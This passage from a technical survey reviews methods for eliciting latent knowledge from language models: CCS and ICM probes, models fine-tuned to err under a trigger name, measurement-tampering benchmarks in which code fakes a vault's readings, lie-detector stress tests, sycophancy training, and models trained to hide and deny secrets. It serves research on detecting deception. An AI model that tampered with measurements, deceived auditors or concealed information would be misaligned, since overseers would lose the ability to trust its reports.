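3. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activations, and do the same for the "No" texts. This normalisation should remove the difference between the two words themselves.
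4. Train a linear probe that turns the normalised activations into a probability that the text is true.

If the probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of p⁺ and the "No" text p⁻, the loss for the pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second rules out the trivial solution in which both are 0.5. After training, the answer is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

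Suppose the activations consist of a single number, which averages 4 over the "Yes" texts and 1 over the "No" texts. For the question about cats, the number is 5 with "Yes" and 0 with "No", so the normalised values are 1 and −1. A probe with a weight of 2 turns these into p⁺ = 0.88 and p⁻ = 0.12. They add up to 1, so the loss is just 0.12², or about 0.014. A weight of 0 would make both probabilities 0.5, for a loss of 0.25.

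A weight of −2 would swap the two probabilities and also give a loss of 0.014, so the loss can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle identify the correct reading without labels.

They tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews to classify as positive or negative and questions about short passages. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. CCS beat the model's own answers by the most on Google's T5, by almost 13 points, but did 2 points worse on one model. Its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt as that of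 the models' own answers.

In the most interesting test for latent knowledge, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with several questions and wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. UnifiedQA therefore seems to have had knowledge that its answers didn't reflect. But a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA may have done worse simply because the prefix was unfamiliar.

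Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method, did nearly as well, with an accuracy of 70.1 per cent. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. PCA does not use the logic of negation, so most of the success came from comparing paired texts and little from the loss.

### Features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, for instance 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if not. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has the loss

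[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The terms in the first bracket cancel, and either h or 1 − h is always 0, so the loss is 0. No probe can have a lower loss, so a probe for letter counts does at least as well as a probe for truth. A second theorem shows that one can reverse any trained probe's answers to any chosen questions without changing the loss, provided the loss treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

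The theorems refute the argument that a low loss is evidence of knowledge. They don't show that a linear probe could read letter counts from the activations, or that training would find such a probe. Which feature the probe finds depends on what is prominent in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues showed in experiments that a prominent feature need not be truth.

They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the accuracy of CCS and PCA on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the level of chance. PCA and many of the CCS probes had learned to distinguish the two words, some of the probes perfectly. In a second experiment, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The methods then predicted Alice's randomly chosen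 opinion rather than whether the review was positive. With a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but it never gave her opinion on the text in question. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, and almost half of them gave Alice's answers on texts about companies and correct answers on other texts. PCA was mostly right on both kinds of text.

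A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but they were difficult to pick out without labels. Farquhar and colleagues expect this difficulty to remain even if researchers add more rules of logic, because representing what various people believe helps a model predict human writing, and a person's beliefs are fairly consistent too. Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably many, for political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous individuals.

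Their experiments are weaker evidence for this than they might seem. As they point out, the probe in the first Alice experiment may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the word in her opinion, rather than represent the opinion itself.

CCS is unreliable even without planted distractions. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) trained it from 30 starting points on each of nine datasets, using the activations of Llama-2-7B, and found that it did not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove distractions by clustering the pairs and normalising each cluster separately, but this hardly helped in a later test that replaced Alice's opinion with a professor's.

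### When does a feature count as a belief?

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested CCS on simple sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" and their negations. On Meta's LLaMA 30B, the probes reached a very low loss but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate. The lowest possible accuracy is 50 per cent, because each probe's output can be read in two ways and the more accurate reading is used. The probes had usually learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. Normalisation gives both groups the same average activations, but these probes were small nonlinear networks, which can use other differences between the groups.

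Labels did not solve the problem. Probes trained on labelled sentences about subjects such as animals and cities classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific facts correctly, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated ones. After further training that included the facts without negation and negated sentences about companies, they classified only 53 to 60 per cent of the negated facts correctly. The probes had learned something that matched truth in sentences without "not".

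Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt that an accurate probe necessarily reveals a belief. They imagine a forecaster who always predicts shares correctly by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts contain only information from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. A CCS probe's probabilities also aren't the model's degrees of confidence. In the example about cats, raising the weight from 2 to 4 moves p⁺ from 0.88 to 0.98 and lowers the loss, however unsure the model is.

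A year later, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four standards that a representation should meet to count as a belief.

| Standard | Requirement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right where the model should know the answer | People can test this only on settled questions, where "true" coincides with "accepted by scientists" |
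| Coherence | It obeys logic and probability, and rephrasing a sentence does not change it | Many other properties are coherent too |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for all subjects | The direction that separates true from false seems to differ between plain and negated sentences |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Nobody understands the model's overall procedure well enough to say what a changed belief should do |

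A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is and that it isn't. Testing use requires an intervention, as in the Othello experiments. Researchers could push the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false" and see whether the model stops recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

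For facts that people can't check, uniformity across subjects matters most, since it would justify trusting a probe on subjects where researchers haven't tested it. Evidence that the model uses the representation the probe finds is less helpful. A language model that predicts human writing also relies on what informed people believe, so intervening on its representation of those beliefs could change its output in much the same way as intervening on a representation of truth.

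Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a model's beliefs should also be stable over time. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the features separating true from false answers in Google's Gemma 3 can shift during a conversation, such as one about consciousness or chakras. Of 100 CCS probes, 70 classified ordinary factual questions with at least 90 per cent accuracy in an empty conversation, but these were also susceptible to the shift.

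### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced the probe with the model's own predictions. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set of labels D is

U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

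Here yᵢ is the label of statement xᵢ, P is the probability the model gives that label, I(D) counts contradictions, and α, usually between 20 and 50, balances the two terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) the reverse of (3). Suppose α is 50 and the model gives every label in a set the same probability, as in the second column below.

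| Labels for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Probability of each label given the others | Contradictory pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.50 | 0 | −139 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.99 | 2 | −6 |

The first set fits the usual meaning of "harmless". The second reverses every label and is just as consistent, but the model gives it a lower probability because it has learned what the word means. CCS cannot use meaning in this way to distinguish "true" from "false". The last set contains two contradictions (the formula counts each pair in both directions) but gets the best score because identical labels are easy to predict. The search therefore has to remove contradictions as well as penalise them.

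The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradiction this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T decreases over time. Early on, when T is high, this lets the search escape a bad start. Wen and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

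The experiments used versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text. The tasks were to check solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and decide which of two replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca).

| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
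| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from one person each) |

Labels with as many errors as ICM's, but with the errors placed at random, produced worse results. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's understanding of the task. They also trained a chat assistant from Claude Sonnet 4 with ICM labels in place of human preferences. On average it scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, though it was worse at maths and coding.

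In the experiment closest to ELK, the task was to say which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. People find this hard to judge. Five human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time, while ICM reached 80 per cent, about the same as fine-tuning on the correct answers. The model could evidently recognise patterns that the annotators missed, and it did so without anyone labelling examples. The researchers could confirm the result because the bloggers' gender was on record.

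ICM did no better than chance on a task that the researchers had made impossible. They asked which of two poems was better, but counted as correct whichever one mentioned the sun. This preference was arbitrary, so the model had no latent knowledge of it for ICM to elicit. ICM still produces a complete set of labels in such a case, but they reflect whatever idea of a good poem is most natural to the model.

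*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, under which a set of answers has a short description if the model gives them a high joint probability. Choosing the most coherent answers then means choosing the simplest explanation under that prior, and the paper argues that a pretrained model is the best prior available in practice. But that prior comes from human writing. If people share a consistent mistake, the labels they would give also predict one another. The result on TruthfulQA shows that ICM can avoid popular misconceptions, but better-informed writers have already corrected those, so the result is weaker evidence about mistakes that nobody has noticed.

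### Three stress tests

The usual test datasets have three convenient properties, according to Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack each of these properties and compared several kinds of method on Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters:

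- CCS and PCA probes, which use no labels.
- Bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, then labels them again with its earlier answers in the prompt, and so on. The labels are about as accurate as ICM's and much cheaper to produce.
- An easy-to-hard probe, trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.
- Combinations, such as a probe trained on the CCS loss and the easy labels together, or a weighted vote of 128 or 256 probes.

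The test of prominence used pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. When the prompt said that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2.

When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, every method except the votes of PCA probes produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. All of them followed the prompt when it asked about political leaning. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

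Unbalanced data are a particular problem for CCS because of the normalisation. If every statement in the training data is true, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". CCS and PCA did get worse when all the maths solutions in the training data were correct. But they did as well as usual or better when all the solutions were incorrect, which Canavan and colleagues did not expect.

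A more realistic test was to detect malicious sequences of computer commands when 99 or 100 per cent of the sequences in the training data were safe. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. The easy-to-hard probe scored 0.87 on the larger model. It learned only from statements about numbers, so the share of safe sequences in the training data did not affect it. No other method exceeded 0.75. On the smaller model, the easy-to-hard probe scored 0.67, although CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data.

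To test the methods on questions without a definite answer, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores and opinions something in between. The researchers measured the share of the variance in scores that came from differences among the maths solutions. If correct solutions score 2, incorrect ones −2 and all opinions 0, the share is 100 per cent. If half the opinions instead score 2 and half −2, it is 50 per cent. Every label-free or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60 per cent, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. The artificial mixture may partly explain these low shares, since CCS mainly separated maths from politics.

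The combined methods sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so the full version of ICM might do better. But their label-free probes had some help from labels, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide which of a probe's two outputs meant "true". People who used such a probe on questions they could not answer would have to make this choice without the answers. They also could not easily tell if the probe had labelled statements by political leaning instead of truth.

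## Models with planted errors and tampered measurements

An ordinary language model that gives a wrong answer may not have learned the right one. To test whether a probe can recover knowledge that a model doesn't report, researchers therefore need a model that represents the right answer internally but gives a different one. Several groups have built such models by fine-tuning them to make mistakes in certain situations or training them on measurements that can be tampered with.

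### A name that triggers mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. They trained each model to answer correctly when one name appeared in the prompt (the truthful context) and to give systematically wrong answers when a different name appeared (the erring context).

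The wrong answers follow simple rules. In the erring context, a model adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so it accepts 27 + 48 = 85 and rejects 27 + 48 = 75. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, it instead answers whether the city is east of Greenwich.

The researchers also ranked the questions by difficulty, for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum or by how small a city is. They trained linear probes on the easiest quarter in the truthful context and tested them on the hardest quarter in the erring context. This tests whether the probes generalise from easy to hard questions and across contexts at the same time. The setup resembles the position of people who can check only simple cases, on which the model happens to be right.

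They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. From this ranking score they calculated

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict the wrong answers in the erring context, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in the truthful context. On hard questions these were 0.53 and 0.87 on average. The best probe, an ordinary logistic regression trained with labels and applied to the activations for both possible answers to each question, scored 0.79 and so recovered about three quarters of the gap. When training and testing both included questions of every difficulty, it recovered 89 per cent. On hard questions, the share it recovered ranged from 92 per cent for hemispheres to 40 per cent for science questions, with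 subtraction at 49 per cent.

The result was not guaranteed. In the truthful context, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained there could learn to read either. This is a small version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. In the erring context, probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes switched to the model's wrong output.

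Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed a rule for choosing a layer that needs no examples from the context where the model errs. The probe is scored at each layer on questions like those it was trained on, and the rule picks the earliest layer where its margin above chance is at least 95 per cent of the margin at its best layer. If chance is 0.50 and the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that scores at least 0.88.

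The later layers still contained the correct answer. When the researchers trained a probe with correct labels in the erring context itself, it scored 0.862 on the final layer, almost the same as in the truthful context (0.867). But a probe trained in a different context could pick out the wrong signal. Label-free methods such as CCS seldom followed the model's output, but they recovered only 54 per cent of the gap. They did even worse when their training data also included hard questions and the erring context, although methods without labels are supposed to be able to use such data.

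### Detecting the mistake or the name

The same experiment included a simple form of anomaly detection, the approach that ARC had proposed for the SmartVault. For each question, Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of the probes at every layer into a list x. They calculated the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these lists for easy questions in the truthful context, and measured how unusual a new list was by its Mahalanobis distance:

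d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

With a single probe, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also takes into account which outputs normally rise and fall together. Although the detector was never given an example of the erring context, it assigned a hard question in that context a larger distance than a hard question in the truthful context with a probability of up to 0.95, averaged over the datasets.

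But every normal example contained one name and every anomalous example another, so a detector could do well by flagging the unfamiliar name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 for each context and tested the detectors on previously unseen names. In a comparison on Mistral 7B, detection improved on only one dataset. On the others it was no better, and often much worse.

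With the new names, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance between activations averaged 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. On arithmetic, the best detectors were close to perfect. On judging whether a review was positive, the average over all detectors was about 0.5 for both models, although both had learned to answer differently in the two contexts. Some of Llama's other low scores are weaker evidence against the detectors, because fine-tuning had hardly taught it to err on those tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, so the 0.95 is evidence only about the one convenient design that produced it.

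### A vault written in Python

In the SmartVault, no name announces that something is wrong. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, came closer to that situation by training models to predict measurements, some of which had been faked. One of their four datasets turns the vault into short computer programs. Each program begins with a list that contains an object called "Diamond". A "protector" and a "robber" then carry out several actions each, and three measurements follow. In one example, the robber removes the diamond but all three measurements look normal, because the protector's code has tampered with them:

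| Measurement | Normal result | How the code fakes it |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest shine of any object | 5 | Replaces the measuring function with one that always returns 5 |
| Greatest hardness of any object | 5 | Adds a rock that is as hard as a diamond |
| Printed contents of the vault | Include "Diamond" | Replaces the printed description with a fixed text |

In another example, the protector puts a piece of shiny glass at the end of the list. The robber takes the last item, so it takes the glass and leaves the diamond. The measurements are the same as in the first example, but here they are correct.

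The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, built only from simple actions that never produce three false readings, so their measurements can be treated as true labels. Another 20,000 untrusted programs also used more complicated actions. In 40 per cent of these the diamond was safe and all three measurements were positive, in 10 per cent all three were positive but fake, in 35 per cent all three were negative, and in 15 per cent some were positive and others negative. The developers' side of the experiment knows the measurements but not which positive ones are fake.

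Roger and colleagues trained a code model with 350 million parameters to predict the measurements, then compared several ways of turning it into a detector. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a random program with a safe diamond above a random program with three fake readings.

The most successful method used programs whose measurements contradicted each other. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, at least one has been tampered with. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these programs from trusted ones, then applied it to programs with three positive measurements, hoping that complete tampering would resemble failed tampering. This probe scored 0.93. They trained a second probe to distinguish trusted from untrusted programs with positive measurements, assuming that programs with faked measurements would look stranger than the rest.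 It scored 0.91.

A third method, exclusion fine-tuning, scored 0.89. It stops training the model's overall verdict on the untrusted programs with three positive measurements, so that the verdict might come to depend on the diamond rather than the tricks. But one part of the procedure scored 0.90 by itself, and the researchers doubt that their explanation accounts for the result.

Deciding which programs to reject requires a threshold as well as a ranking. Roger and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the unlabelled scores, one for the presumed fakes and one for the genuine cases, and set a threshold intended to miss 5 per cent of the fakes. It missed 3.8 per cent with one probe and 3.5 per cent with the other.

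These are good results for methods that use no labelled fakes, but it is less clear what the probes detect. The test left out programs in which the diamond was safe and at least one measurement would have been positive without it, which made up half of the generated data. In the remaining programs, "the diamond is there" and "nobody has tampered" are true in nearly the same cases, so we cannot tell from a high score which of the two a probe detects. This ambiguity is acceptable for the researchers' purpose, because punishing an AI system for either a missing diamond or tampering would discourage it from faking its results. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault.

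The model may also have learned regularities of the dataset instead of working out what the programs do. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and other common words with random letters, the scores hardly changed.

The methods did worse on the other three datasets. One consists of stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI system that must earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditor. The contradiction probe was the best method on these stories, but it did far worse than a probe trained on the true answers. It was also the best method on an artificial dataset about edited texts. In the most realistic dataset, the task was to recognise programs that pass all their tests but are still wrong, and no method beat ordinary fine-tuning.

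Roger and colleagues could not say whether the methods or the datasets were at fault. A program that fails one test and passes another usually just has a bug, so the mixed result is no evidence of tampering and gives the contradiction probe nothing to learn from. The model for this dataset also predicted the test results poorly.

### Telling the model who is judging

The vault experiment divides the data into trusted and untrusted cases but doesn't tell the model which is which. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* puts this information in the prompt, then asks for the answer an ideal evaluator would want. Its two experiments compare the method with training on the same data, either without descriptions of the evaluator or with descriptions assigned at random.

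In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on political texts written from four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the position in each prompt. They then asked the model for an "unbiased" text, a description that never occurred in training. An automated grader compared the model's answers to pairs of requests from opposite political sides. It judged 64.8 per cent of the pairs even-handed, versus 49.8 per cent without descriptions and 49.4 per cent with random ones.

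The original model had scored 82.0 per cent before any of this training, so the method undid a little under half of the damage from the biased texts. However, the original model refused requests more often. The grader and the model that wrote the training texts also both came from Anthropic's Claude family, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

The second experiment is closer to ELK because its questions have right answers. A user proposes the answer to a one-digit addition, and Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, has to say whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility s, which the prompt states:

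| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| The user's answer is right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| The user's answer is wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. When s is above 1, a model gets more reward for agreeing with a wrong answer than for correcting it. If the values are evenly spread, their average is 1, so a model that isn't given s gets the same average reward by always agreeing as by always being honest. If the prompt states s, a model can do better than either policy by agreeing when s is above 1 and being honest when it is below 1.

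When using the model, the researchers set s to 0. The model then accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent without descriptions and 47.6 per cent with random ones. Its overall accuracy was 73.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent. These are averages over nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point. In three runs, the method failed and the model kept agreeing with users much as it had before training.

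The experiment is easier than the SmartVault in one important respect. Evaluators with s below 1 already reward the honest answer in every case, so the ideal evaluator only continues a pattern in the training data. In the SmartVault, no available evaluator would reward the answer "the diamond is gone" if the camera footage were perfectly faked. A model asked to satisfy an ideal evaluator might therefore answer as if that evaluator never gave in to flattery but still believed the cameras.

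### Lie detectors and role-play

In the first experiment, fine-tuning had linked a name to wrong answers. Language models also produce falsehoods when they play a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses this role-play to test probes that other researchers had trained to recognise true statements, lies or deception.

The researchers wrote prompts for 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answered about a hundred yes-or-no questions per character, once in the role and once as an ordinary assistant. After checks by a language model and a person, 8,916 answers remained. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant. A sincere flat-earther would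 not be lying in the usual sense, but the answer would still mislead a user who wants to know the shape of the Earth.

Most of the eight earlier probes did well at first, with ranking scores between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But as with the two names, the prompt revealed which answers were false, because all the false answers followed a character's prompt and all the true ones followed the assistant's. The researchers therefore tested the probes again with the true and false answers both placed after the character's prompt.

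They also built three datasets to find out what else the probes might be reading. In the first, earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable than the true one. In the second, the model played a character who privately held a false belief but had no instruction to express it. The third set truth against obedience. The prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers would be "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is the reverse. The table gives the results of five existing types of probe and one new one on Llama 3.3 70B:

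| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
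| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Simple facts, some with orders to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score far below 0.5 means that a probe reliably ranks the false answer above the true one. The probe that scored 0.032 therefore detects obedience very well in this test. Obedient answers are usually also true in ordinary training data, so training did not force the probe to separate the two. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 here, and it got the direction wrong in other tests.

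Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. They added questions for which the prompt orders a wrong answer, paired each with both the true and the false answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was true. The true answer in this data is therefore not always the one the prompt asks for, so the perfect score in the last column is expected. The score of 0.976 is more informative because the probe was not trained on examples involving a character. That score was at least 0.900 on all three models.

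This is encouraging for probes trained on simple labelled facts. It shows that they can transfer to new contexts, but not that they can transfer to harder questions, because the researchers kept only questions that every model answered correctly as an assistant. The researchers also expect to find more misleading signals. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the three special datasets but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, and nobody has identified the reason.

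### Planted errors and learned ones

To make the erring models of 2023 truthful in one context, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned them on correct answers to hard questions as well as easy ones. The probes were trained only on easy questions, but the models' own training on the hard ones may have made the correct answers easier to find in their activations. A real system might lack this advantage, as in the SmartVault, where nobody can supply correct answers to the hard questions. The models in the measurement experiment are more realistic in this respect, because they were trained only on measurements, including the fake ones.

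A more serious difference is that a model that answers correctly under one name and wrongly under another has to represent which case it is in. It can also work out the right answer before replacing it with the wrong one, which would explain why the middle layers were the most useful. A human simulator does not need to make this distinction, because the same rule gives true answers wherever people can check. A probe trained on easy questions might then read people's beliefs at every layer, and no change in the model's behaviour would reveal the problem. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this case. They also doubt that a model keeps every character's beliefs available in every context, since it has limited room for them.

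Fine-tuning a model to give a false answer might also stop it from believing the true one. In that case, a detector that classifies the answer as honest would be right and the experimenters' label would be wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026), the source of the follow-up question in the table, reviews how researchers verified beliefs in seven families of models trained to lie, and presents new evidence that some of these models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

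Tampering written by people is also likely to be easier to detect than tampering selected by training. The actions in the Python vault came from 105 templates, none of them chosen to escape a detector. Rewarding an AI system for good measurements would discourage tampering that only partly succeeds, and so would remove the contradictory readings that the best probe learned from. Roger and colleagues suggest that developers could produce partly successful tampering deliberately, for example by training a copy of the system with a smaller penalty for contradictions. It is an open question whether the copy's failed tampering would resemble the original system's successful tampering.

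Before any of the training on additions, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 47.4 per cent of users' wrong answers, an error the experimenters had not planted. It presumably learned to do this in its ordinary training, though the experiment did not examine its activations to see whether it had worked out the correct sum. Mallen and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by fine-tuning a model on ordinary human preferences, with nothing in the prompt to indicate which judgements are reliable, and then checking whether a probe can find the answers in which the model repeats its raters' mistakes.

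## Models trained to keep a secret

The models with planted errors answered yes or no, so a probe only had to separate two labels. Researchers have also planted whole pieces of information that a model uses but refuses to reveal. An auditor then tries to find out what the model is hiding, and the experimenters can score every guess because they chose the secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three families of such models:

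- One family plays a guessing game. The model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, gives hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never writes the word. Its 300 training conversations don't contain the word either, so it has to work it out from hints, for example that alchemists dreamed of making the substance from lead. Another 150 examples taught it to refuse demands for the word.
- Another family, also built from Gemma, knows the user's gender. It learned from 500 answers to first-person questions about health, lifestyle and other subjects. In one version all the answers suit a woman, and in the other they all suit a man. If a user asks what gender the model has on record, it denies having any such information.
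- The last family, built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, follows a hidden instruction. Each prompt contains an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model might answer in the style of a telegram, for example, but it will not reveal what the instruction was.

No training example states the word or the gender, just as none stated that "City 50337" was Paris, which GPT-3.5 inferred from distances alone. The models clearly use their secrets, because on tasks that require the secret they did about as well as the original models did when the prompt stated it.

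### What an auditor can find

In each trial, a small language model acts as the auditor. It is given a prompt, the secretive model's answer and the output of one technique. It gets one guess at the word or the gender. It gets five guesses at the instruction, and only the closest one counts.

Some techniques need only text. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so an auditor can write the beginning of an answer that leads up to the secret and let the model finish it. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, because a model that learned to keep its secret while answering as the assistant may not keep it when writing as the user.

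Other techniques use the activations. The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and runs them through the model's last step, which normally turns the final activations into probabilities for the next word. This produces a list of words the model is leaning towards at that point. A variant lists the words whose vectors are most similar to the activations.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. To pick out the features most likely to concern the secret, Cywiński and colleagues calculated

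score = average activation × log(1 / d)

where d is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on one word in a thousand scores 13.8. A feature with an average of 10 that is active half the time scores only 6.9. The auditor then reads short descriptions of the top features.

The table gives the percentage success rates for prompts that directly demand the secret. For the hidden instruction, the number is a rating of how similar the best guess was to the true instruction.

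| What the auditor sees besides the prompt and answer | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Words most similar to the activations | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Descriptions of autoencoder features | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| An answer written with random noise in the activations | 1 | 17 | 57 |
| The model's continuation of a begun answer | 4 | 96 | 95 |
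| The model's continuation of a user's message | 7 | 97 | 98 |

Giving the model the start of a text to continue works almost perfectly on two of the secrets and requires no access to the model's internals. Among techniques that do use the internals, the best one depends on the secret, so an auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect could not choose it in advance.

Every technique does badly on the secret word. Fine-tuning had strongly suppressed that one English word, and success improved when the auditor asked for it in another language. A model can also refuse a demand without using its secret, so the word may hardly appear in the activations even though the weights still encode it. When the prompts asked only for a hint, the auditor guessed the word 42 per cent of the time from the hints alone and 84 per cent with the logit lens. With word lists from the original Gemma model,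 which has no secret, the auditor's success fell to 19 per cent, so the useful information came from the fine-tuning.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the training data for the word and gender models included no unrelated text. This biased the models' activations towards the secret in general, so internal techniques did unrealistically well on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues therefore added ten times as much ordinary conversation to the training data.

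### Activation oracles

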